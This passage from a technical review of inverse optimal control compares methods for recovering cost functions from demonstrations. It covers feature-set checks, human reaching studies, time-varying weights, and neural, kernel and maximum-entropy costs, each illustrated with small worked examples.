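Before estimating weights, the analyst can check whether any weighting of the chosen features would fit the recording. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, measure the distance from the recording to the nearest trajectory that is globally optimal for some non-negative combination of the features. If this distance is large, the analyst should change the set of features. They prefer this distance to the KKT residual because the threshold for a small residual varies widely between problems, and even within one problem.

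When the features and constraints are convex, a linear program can check whether the distance is exactly zero. Otherwise, computing the distance is as hard as solving the bilevel problem globally, so the 2022 paper gives lower and upper bounds on it.

- **Upper bound.** Any optimal trajectory gives one, and a local bilevel search finds a reasonably close one.
- **Lower bound.** The optimality equations contain products of weights and trajectory values, which make the problem nonconvex. The method replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of all these variables to be positive semidefinite. The resulting convex problem allows everything the original did and more, so its minimum cannot exceed the true distance.

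If the lower bound is greater than the error the analyst can tolerate, no choice of weights will help.

In a toy example with five quadratic features and 100 noisy copies of a two-dimensional observation, the lower bound averaged 3.78 and the true distance 4.09. The local search also reached 4.09. The KKT method chose costs whose optima were 6.98 away on average, so judging the features by its result would have made them look much worse than they were. In their present form, the bounds require convex quadratic features and linear constraints. Bečanović and colleagues say that complex mechanical systems require extensions, and they had not yet applied the test to real data.

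The test can reject a list of features but cannot confirm one. In the missing-feature example, the distance from the recording to the nearest trajectory that is optimal for x² and squared control is about 0.21. If every reading had an error of about 0.1, the distance for a correct list would typically be nearly as large.

### Human arm movement as a case study

Several of the many costs researchers have proposed for reaching movements predict nearly the same path between two points. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, designed a task to tell them apart. Twenty people sat in front of a tall vertical bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip at whatever height they liked. Each did this 20 times from each of five starting postures. Because people could choose the height, costs that predict similar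 movements to a fixed point predicted clearly different movements in this task.

The list had eight candidate costs from earlier research: hand jerk, joint jerk, joint acceleration, torque, torque change, mechanical energy (the absolute work done by the joint torques), neural effort, and a "geodesic" cost that favours the shortest path as measured by kinetic energy. A bilevel method with a derivative-free search fitted one set of constant weights to each person's average movements from all five postures. The analysis required solving roughly 10,000 forward problems.

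Energy made up about 40% of the total cost on average, and joint smoothness (acceleration and jerk together) about 35%. For 15 of the 20 people, the cost was essentially a mixture of energy and joint acceleration. Berret and colleagues then fixed the ratio of these two weights at 10 to 1 for everyone and compared this composite with each single cost. Joint smoothness alone predicted where people touched the bar to within about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the composite and 11 cm for energy. But only the composite predicted the shapes of the paths well. Joint smoothness predicted paths that curved the wrong way from two of the postures, and energy exaggerated the curvature.

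This is good evidence that neither cost is enough by itself, though the comparison somewhat favours the composite because its ratio came from the same movements. The percentages also show only each feature's share of the total cost, not how much it shapes the movement. In the original two-step example, distance accounts for 20 of the 60 units of cost. Including the constant x_0² raises this to 120 of 160 without changing the weights or the behaviour. Similarly, some of the energy share may be work that any path would require.

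Later studies have produced different results about the role of energy. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, a composite cost that added other terms to a kinematic cost had an average path error of 5.5 cm, not significantly different from the 6.2 cm of the kinematic cost alone. The energy cost alone did worst, at 15.5 cm.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed the movements of 15 people from the bar experiment. They dropped both jerk costs and neural effort from the list of candidate costs, added hand velocity and joint velocity, and let the weights change during the movement. In the recovered cost, joint acceleration dominated, torque change contributed in the middle of the movement, and energy hardly mattered. They argue that the earlier cost predicted joint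 angles so poorly (an average error of 15.4°) that many other combinations could have fitted equally badly, and that the role of energy may not be identifiable.

### Weights that change during a movement

Weights that change over time can fit almost any behavior, though people plausibly do change priorities as they move, for example by slowing down near a target to be accurate. No constant non-negative weights fit the expert who dawdles and then rushes, with controls −2 and −6 and states 10, 8, 2. If the control weight may differ between the steps, a distance weight of 1 and control weights of 5 and 0.33 fit perfectly. The analyst would conclude that this expert penalizes movement heavily at first and lightly later, which only restates what the expert did.

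One safeguard is to require each set of weights to last long enough for the data to determine it. The multiphase method of Jin and colleagues assumes that the weights stay constant within a phase and switch at unknown times. It moves a window along the recording, lengthening the window until the recovery matrix determines the weights. If no single set of weights fits, the window must contain a switch. In a recording of people doing squats, the method divided the motion into its phases with over 90% accuracy. It can fail when a window spans two phases and happens to fit weights that belong to neither, though Jin and colleagues did not encounter this in their experiments.

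Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided each reaching movement into equal sections and gave each section its own weights. Their algorithm searches for weights that give the recorded movement a lower cost than a generated alternative. It then solves the forward problem with those weights to get a new alternative, and accepts the change only if the prediction has moved closer to the recording. For one person from the bar experiment, the average error in joint angle on the training movements was 10.4° with constant weights, 6.4° with six sections and 5.6° with eight. The error was about 8° on that person's other movements and on those of a second person. The gap between 5.6° and 8° suggests that some of the improvement was overfitting.

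The 2026 study went much further and used a new section for every two samples. With seven features, this means 3.5 unknown weights per time step. A two-joint arm has two controls, so one trajectory supplies only two control equations per step. Even perfect data from a single posture therefore cannot determine the weights, and repeating the movement does not help, because a given cost predicts the same trajectory each time. When Mehrdad and colleagues fitted each person and posture separately, the starting guess and the regularisation must have decided part of the answer. (They argue that using velocities as well as positions makes the weights easier to identify. With exact data it adds nothing, since the velocities follow from the positions.)

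The separate fits had an average error of 9.6°, against 15.4° for the 2011 weights. The improvement can't all be credited to changing weights, because Berret and colleagues fitted the path of the hand rather than the joint angles over time, and used different features. The 2025 study achieved an error of 10.4° with constant weights, though for only one person, which suggests that these differences matter a lot.

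The most interesting result comes from using a single set of changing weights for all 15 people and all five postures. The count of equations is more favourable here, because five postures can supply up to ten per step. The error averaged 12.5° over the postures, compared with 15.7° for the person-specific weights from 2011. It fell from 16.2° to 7.8° for one posture, but only from 20.2° to 18.0° for the hardest. This supports the idea that people share much of their strategy for this task. By contrast, Menner and colleagues found that the predictive models in their manipulation experiment differed between individuals.

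The dominance of joint acceleration is harder to interpret. If it were the only cost, every movement would follow a straight line in the space of joint angles. This would hold however its weight changed over time, because both joints share the same weight. But Berret and colleagues found that the two joints were only loosely coordinated in movements from two of the five postures, so those movements did not follow straight lines. The smaller cost terms must therefore account for the bends, and these terms depend most on which candidates the analyst listed.

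### The case for prior knowledge

Assumptions about the cost also make it possible to learn from very little data. Johnson and colleagues needed only one trajectory for each of their systems, and Englert and colleagues taught a robot to open a door with two demonstrations. An analyst using a more flexible cost would have to collect many more demonstrations or accept a cost that the data barely determine.

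The other advantage is that the weights can be interpreted. Berret and colleagues decided against adding polynomials to their list because nobody could have said what such terms meant for the brain. Dahmani and colleagues also present interpretable costs as a way to summarise how people trade off performance against effort. For a study of human movement, a cost with meaningful terms can be more useful than one that fits slightly better without them.

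Meaningful cost terms are also risky because people are inclined to believe them. Berret and colleagues acknowledge that a theory in which the brain can combine any objectives to suit the task might be unfalsifiable. Their best protection against this was the bar task, which they chose using what they knew about the candidate costs. Those costs gave different predictions for it, so a wrong one had a good chance of failing.

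## Why nonlinear costs are hard to recover

A cost such as θ_1x² + θ_2x⁴ is nonlinear in the state but linear in its unknown weights, so the KKT and Pontryagin programs handle it like any other list of features. Adding more fixed features mainly increases the amount of data the analyst needs. A neural network is nonlinear in its unknown weights too, so besides requiring more data, it removes the linear equations behind most of the guarantees in the earlier sections.

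### Many costs with the same slopes

The optimality equations contain only derivatives of the cost, evaluated at the recorded states and controls. Suppose that in the two-step example the analyst knows that the control cost is u² but knows nothing about the state cost s(x). The stationarity conditions are

s′(x_2) = −2u_1 = 4 and s′(x_1) + s′(x_2) = −2u_0 = 12.

The recording therefore fixes the slope of s at two points, 4 at x = 2 and 8 at x = 4. Any convex s with these slopes makes the recorded trajectory globally optimal. One such cost is x². Another is

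s(x) = 1.192x² − 0.03x⁴ + 0.001x⁶.

At x = 6, the slope of this cost is 35.04, while the slope of x² is 12. The two costs predict similar behaviour inside the recorded range. Starting from 5, an expert with cost x² moves to 2 and then 1, and an expert with the other cost moves to 1.97 and then 0.92. The gap is larger starting from 20, where the first expert moves to 8 and then 4, and the second moves to 5.5 and then 2.9.

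There is a whole family of such costs, because the analyst can add any function whose slope is zero at the visited states. Here the family is

(1 + 192c)x² − 30c·x⁴ + c·x⁶,

which is convex for every c from 0 to about 0.0028. A second demonstration from 20 would settle the matter, since it requires a slope of 16 at x = 8 and only c = 0 provides that. But if the analyst then allows a term in x⁸, a new family appears that fits both demonstrations.

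The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 6 in the 14 state variables of a seven-joint arm has 38,760 coefficients. Each recorded step supplies at most seven control equations, so the analyst would need more than 5,500 informative steps.

The alternative is to use a regulariser, such as the sparsity penalty, which then determines much of the answer. In the family above, the cost with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients is 0.156x⁴ − 0.0052x⁶. It satisfies the optimality equations, but it falls without limit as x grows, so the forward problem has no solution. If the analyst also requires the cost to be convex, the same penalty selects x², which is correct, but the recording contains no evidence that the cost is convex.

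### What a neural network does to the equations

The KKT program is a quadratic least-squares problem because the unknown weights multiply fixed columns of gradients. With a neural cost, the gradient depends nonlinearly on the network's unknown parameters. The analyst can still eliminate the costates, which enter linearly, but the remaining least-squares problem is no longer quadratic.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the consequences. Let the state cost be

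s(x) = max(0, b_1x)² + max(0, b_2x)².

With b_1 = 1 and b_2 = −1, the state cost is x², so the residual on the two-step recording is zero. Swapping the two weights gives the same cost, so the residual is again zero. At the midpoint between these solutions, both weights are zero, the state cost disappears, and the squared residual is 160. In a convex problem, the midpoint of two best solutions is also a best solution, so this problem is not convex.

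Gradient descent can also get stuck. If it starts from b_1 = b_2 = −0.5, neither unit responds to the positive states in the recording. The residual is 160, but its gradient is zero and the search never moves.

Rank tests are also less informative here than with fixed features, where the null space of a single matrix contains every cost that fits. A rank computed at one solution describes only small changes around that solution, and the analyst still has to separate duplicate descriptions from different costs. In this example, the weights (1, −1), (1, −3) and (0.6, 0.8) all fit perfectly but describe costs that differ for negative x, while (−1, 1) also fits but describes the same cost as (1, −1). The uniqueness theorems for quadratic costs do not help either.

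Pauwels and colleagues prove that the set of cost functions that explain the data is a convex cone, so the average of two such functions also explains the data. Averaging the two networks' outputs therefore gives another valid cost function, while averaging their weights gives a cost of zero.

Some nonlinear parameters can be recovered without difficulty. An unknown target, as in the missing-feature example, only requires adding the feature x. Even the cost w|x|^p, with both w and p unknown, has a unique solution in the two-step example. The slope at 4 is twice the slope at 2, so p = 2, and then w = 1.

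Englert and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear cost parameters on the same task. A simulated arm had to stay near a target from step 25 to step 30 of a 50-step movement, and they used inverse KKT to recover when this cost was active. One version had a separate weight for each step, another used 30 fixed basis functions, and a third described the weights as a Gaussian curve with an unknown height, centre and width. All three recovered the right period. The Gaussian version had only three parameters, but its optimization problem was no longer convex and needed several restarts. Englert and colleagues preferred the 30 basis functions. For problems with a few nonlinear parameters, they suggest searching over those parameters in an outer loop and solving for the linear weights analytically.

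### Kernels and polynomials

A kernel method avoids hand-made features while keeping the unknowns linear. In the kernel version of inverse KKT, the cost at time t is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each demonstrated state:

c_t(x) = Σ_d α_{t,d} k(x, x̂_{t,d}).

Only the heights α are unknown. The squared residual is quadratic in them, so the analyst minimises αᵀΩα subject to Σα = 1. Englert and colleagues state that this problem has a unique solution.

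The method learns a cost without hand-made features by solving an efficient convex program, but it generalises poorly. In the line-touching task, its error was 0.95 on the four training motions and 66.07 on the eight test motions. With hand-made features, the errors were 0.027 and 0.47. Englert and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation to the simple kernel at each time step and suggest combining several kernels. Far from the demonstrations, every kernel is close to zero, so the cost is nearly flat and gives the motion planner almost no guidance.

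The formula itself is also a problem, because a Gaussian bump has zero slope at its centre. With a single demonstration, the residual is therefore zero for any heights, and the solution is not unique. The heights must add up to one, so at least one is positive, which gives the demonstrated state at that time step the highest cost. The KKT equations do not rule this out because they also hold at a maximum.

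The polynomial method of Pauwels and colleagues excludes maxima and remains convex, but it does not give a unique answer. For n recorded pairs (x_i, u_i), a polynomial that fits any recording is

∏ ‖x − x_i‖² ‖u − u_i‖²

The polynomial has degree 4n, or 80 for 20 points. The analyst therefore has to keep the degree well below this, and can use the method's error bound to judge how fast the degree can grow with the amount of data.

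### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that usually favours smooth ones. Levine, Popović and Koltun used one in 2011 to represent the reward as a nonlinear function. According to Englert and colleagues, the method chooses the reward and the kernel's parameters together by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The demonstrations can therefore influence how smooth the reward is and which inputs matter, whereas inverse KKT with a kernel uses settings fixed in advance.

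The likelihood is expensive to compute in continuous spaces. Levine and Koltun addressed this in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) with a local approximation. They assume that more expensive control sequences are exponentially less likely, and replace the cost near the demonstration with a quadratic. In terms of costs instead of rewards, the method minimises

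½ gᵀH⁻¹g − ½ log det H,

where g is the gradient of the total cost with respect to the controls and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term penalises demonstrations that are far from the bottom of the valley. The second favours steep valleys, which rules out the zero cost without a separate rule for the scale.

In the two-step example, the first term equals the extra cost of the demonstration. For q = 2 it is 7.3, the same as the smallest HJB gap. With one perfect recording, the second term raises the estimate slightly, to q = 1.02.

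The formula works for any parameterisation with the necessary derivatives, including a Gaussian process or a neural network. It doesn't require solving the forward problem, and the expert only has to be locally optimal. Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage because global optimality is a stronger assumption. But as with Pontryagin methods, a global planner using the recovered cost may find a much better solution away from the demonstration. The likelihood is also generally not convex in the parameters.

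### Training a network through the solver

Jin and colleagues argue that earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods cannot directly learn a cost that is nonlinear in its parameters, because those methods rely on the cost being linear in its weights. Their own method, Pontryagin differentiable programming, can learn such a cost because it needs only the derivative of the optimal trajectory with respect to each parameter. It computes these derivatives by solving an auxiliary LQR problem. This problem keeps the same form for a neural cost, but it has one column per network parameter, so it becomes slower to solve for large networks.

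For the two-link robot arm, the state cost was a small network with one hidden layer. A separate control cost of 0.0001‖u‖² and the dynamics were both kept fixed, because learning either one made the forward problem unstable. The trained cost reproduced the demonstrations much better than a popular adversarial imitation method. A small error remained, which the paper attributes to the demonstrations not being exactly optimal for any cost the network could represent.

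Like other bilevel methods, this one fits the behaviour directly but is not guaranteed to find the best fit. A neural cost also makes the forward problem harder, because it can have many local minima and the solver may find the wrong one.

### The maximum-entropy model

Maximum-entropy methods replace the perfectly optimal expert with a random one. In the version that Ghanem and colleagues use, which builds on work by Ziebart and colleagues from 2008, the expert produces trajectory τ with probability

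p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ.

Cheap trajectories are the most likely, but expensive ones can occur, so the model can accommodate imperfect demonstrations. Z is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The analyst chooses the cost parameters that make the demonstrations most probable, which means minimising

average cost of the demonstrations + log Z.

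The scale of the cost now measures how random the expert is. In the two-step example, covering the whole distance in one jump has a cost 40 higher than that of the optimal plan, so it is e⁴⁰ times less likely. If the analyst divides the cost by ten, the jump is only e⁴, or about 55, times less likely.

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, log Z is a convex function of the weights, so the whole problem is convex. At the solution, the model's expected features match those of the demonstrations. A neural cost removes this convexity too, but the gradient is still simple. It is the average of ∂c/∂θ over the demonstrations minus its average over trajectories from the model. Computing it does not require derivatives of the dynamics or of the cost with respect to the state.

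The difficulty is Z, which involves every possible trajectory. According to *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, some methods in this family discretise the states and controls, while others represent the expert's random policy with a standard family of distributions or a deep network.

A common approach is to estimate Z from samples, but a poor set of samples gives a poor cost. Suppose the analyst in the two-step example compares the demonstration only with doing nothing. The demonstration costs 20q + 40 and doing nothing costs 200q, so its probability within this pair is

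1/(1 + e^{40 − 180q}).

This keeps rising as q grows, so the best estimate is infinite. If the analyst adds the single jump, whose cost is 100 for every q, the estimate becomes 0.51. The true value is 1, and the demonstration is not optimal under either estimate.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, note that a trajectory missing from the sample can be more probable than the demonstration. Their algorithm therefore generates its samples by solving the forward problem, like the one in the reaching studies. For a simulated point avoiding obstacles, it needed six iterations with one obstacle and two iterations with either four or five. They kept a weighted sum of features for the cost. It is less flexible than a neural network, but ordinary optimal control solvers can use it easily and people can interpret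 the weights.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel combined sampling with a neural cost in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). Their method alternates between improving the cost and training a policy to minimise it, and the policy supplies the samples. Since a policy q(τ) produces some trajectories more often than others, each sample receives a correction:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(−c(τ_j))/q(τ_j).

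As training proceeds, the policy produces lower-cost trajectories, which contribute most to Z. Early on, however, one sample can dominate the estimate of Z. If one trajectory's cost is 10 lower than that of another equally likely under the policy, its weight is about 22,000 times as large.

Englert and colleagues report that Finn and colleagues tested the method on robot manipulation, using another neural network to extract some of the inputs from camera images. Finn and colleagues also needed regularisers, including one that favoured costs that fall steadily along the demonstration. The method doesn't need a model of the dynamics, which Englert and colleagues see as its main difference from inverse KKT. It does not certify that the demonstration is optimal or test whether the cost is unique.

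### Learning a neural cost recursively

Ghanem and colleagues wanted to update a neural cost after every new observation instead of collecting a large batch. Guided cost learning is awkward for this because log Z contains the logarithm of a sum over all the samples, which does not split into one term per observation. They replace it with an upper bound. Apart from constants, the new objective is

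(1/N) Σ_i [c(expert trajectory i) − c(sampled trajectory i)].

Each update lowers the cost of what the expert did and raises the cost of what the current policy did. With all derivatives taken with respect to the network parameters θ, the update is

P_i = [(P_{i−1} + Q)⁻¹ + ∇²c(expert) − ∇²c(sample)]⁻¹,

θ_i = θ_{i−1} − P_i [∇c(expert) − ∇c(sample)].

The matrix P acts as an adaptive step size, as in an extended Kalman filter, and Q stops it from shrinking to zero. After each update, the policy, a planner called model predictive path integral control (MPPI), adapts to the new cost. MPPI simulates many random control sequences and gives more weight to those with lower cost.

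The bound requires the cost to stay between fixed limits and the sampling density to stay between positive limits. When all the samples have similar costs, the bound exceeds the original objective by roughly the whole permitted range of costs. Because this gap changes with θ, the bound and the original objective can have different minima.

The two objectives also behave differently when the sample is poor. In the two-step example, if doing nothing is the only alternative, the new objective is 40 − 180q. It keeps falling at the same rate as q grows, whereas the likelihood levels off once the demonstration is far more probable than the alternative. The limits on the cost, the small steps and the changing policy therefore have to stop q from growing indefinitely.

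The second derivatives can also stop P from being positive definite, and then an update can go in the wrong direction. If the cost is linear in its weights, the second derivatives are zero and P grows by Q at every step.

Ghanem and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated control tasks, with 12 runs per task. Each run used the states from a single expert trajectory, without the controls. The table compares the average reward over all training episodes, scaled so that the expert's reward is 1.

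| Task | Ghanem and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.993 ± 0.013 | 0.953 ± 0.069 |
| MountainCar | 0.68 ± 0.32 | 0.253 ± 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.496 ± 0.59 | −0.226 ± 1.27 |
| Hopper | 0.803 ± 0.11 | 0.799 ± 0.15 |

The MountainCar result is impressive, and Hopper is a tie. Averaging over all episodes favors methods that learn quickly, so the table is better evidence of learning speed than of final quality. Ghanem and colleagues also gave every method the same MPPI planner instead of its original policy. This makes the comparison more uniform, but the other methods were designed for different policies. They did tune the other methods' settings by grid search.

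In another test, a moving target had to learn the reward of a radar that was chasing it. A radar using the learned reward achieved an average true reward of 925, compared with 423 for guided cost learning and less than 200 for two adversarial methods. However, the reward formula in the paper cannot be the one used in the test, because it takes the logarithm of the determinant of a three-by-three matrix built from a single vector, which is always zero.

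All these scores measure behaviour in the task used for learning. Ghanem and colleagues do not compare the shape of the learned cost with that of the true cost, or test whether the learned cost still works after the dynamics change. As the polynomial example shows, good behaviour in familiar states is weak evidence about the cost in other states.

The method is also motivated by real-time use, but it ran about ten times slower than real time on CartPole. An episode took about 30 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, or 0.2 seconds per step, while each step represents 0.02 seconds of simulated time. Most networks in the tests had two hidden layers of 16 units. The CartPole network therefore has about 370 parameters, and P has about 136,000 entries. A network with a million parameters would need a P with a trillion entries. Ghanem and colleagues suggest approximations to P but leave them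 to future work.

### Do the classical conditions allow only simple costs?

Ghanem and colleagues write that methods based on the KKT conditions, Pontryagin's principle and the HJB equation are generally limited to simple parameter estimation and do not use deep neural networks to represent the cost. This is a fair description of the convex residual programs, including recent ones such as *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*.

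Not all methods based on these conditions need hand-made features. The polynomial HJB method and the kernel version of inverse KKT do not. The clearest counterexample is Pontryagin differentiable programming, which trained a neural cost in 2019. Ghanem and colleagues themselves cite it as a method based on Pontryagin's principle. Their narrower claim to be the first to learn a deep neural cost online is more plausible, since Jin and colleagues trained the 2019 cost on a fixed set of demonstrations.

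The optimality conditions allow complex costs. An analyst can represent the cost with a neural network, insert it into the costate equations and minimise the residual by gradient descent, without solving the forward problem. But if the network takes both states and controls as inputs, it can make the residual zero by having zero gradient at every recorded point. Fixing the control cost prevents this, although the fitted trajectory could still be a maximum or a saddle point of the cost.

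A compromise is to learn the features with a network and keep the cost linear in the final weights. The Aalto University project proposes a similar approach, with a quadratic cost in Koopman observables. Once the observables are fixed, a rank test can again check whether the weights are unique, but it can't show whether different observables would have explained the recording equally well.
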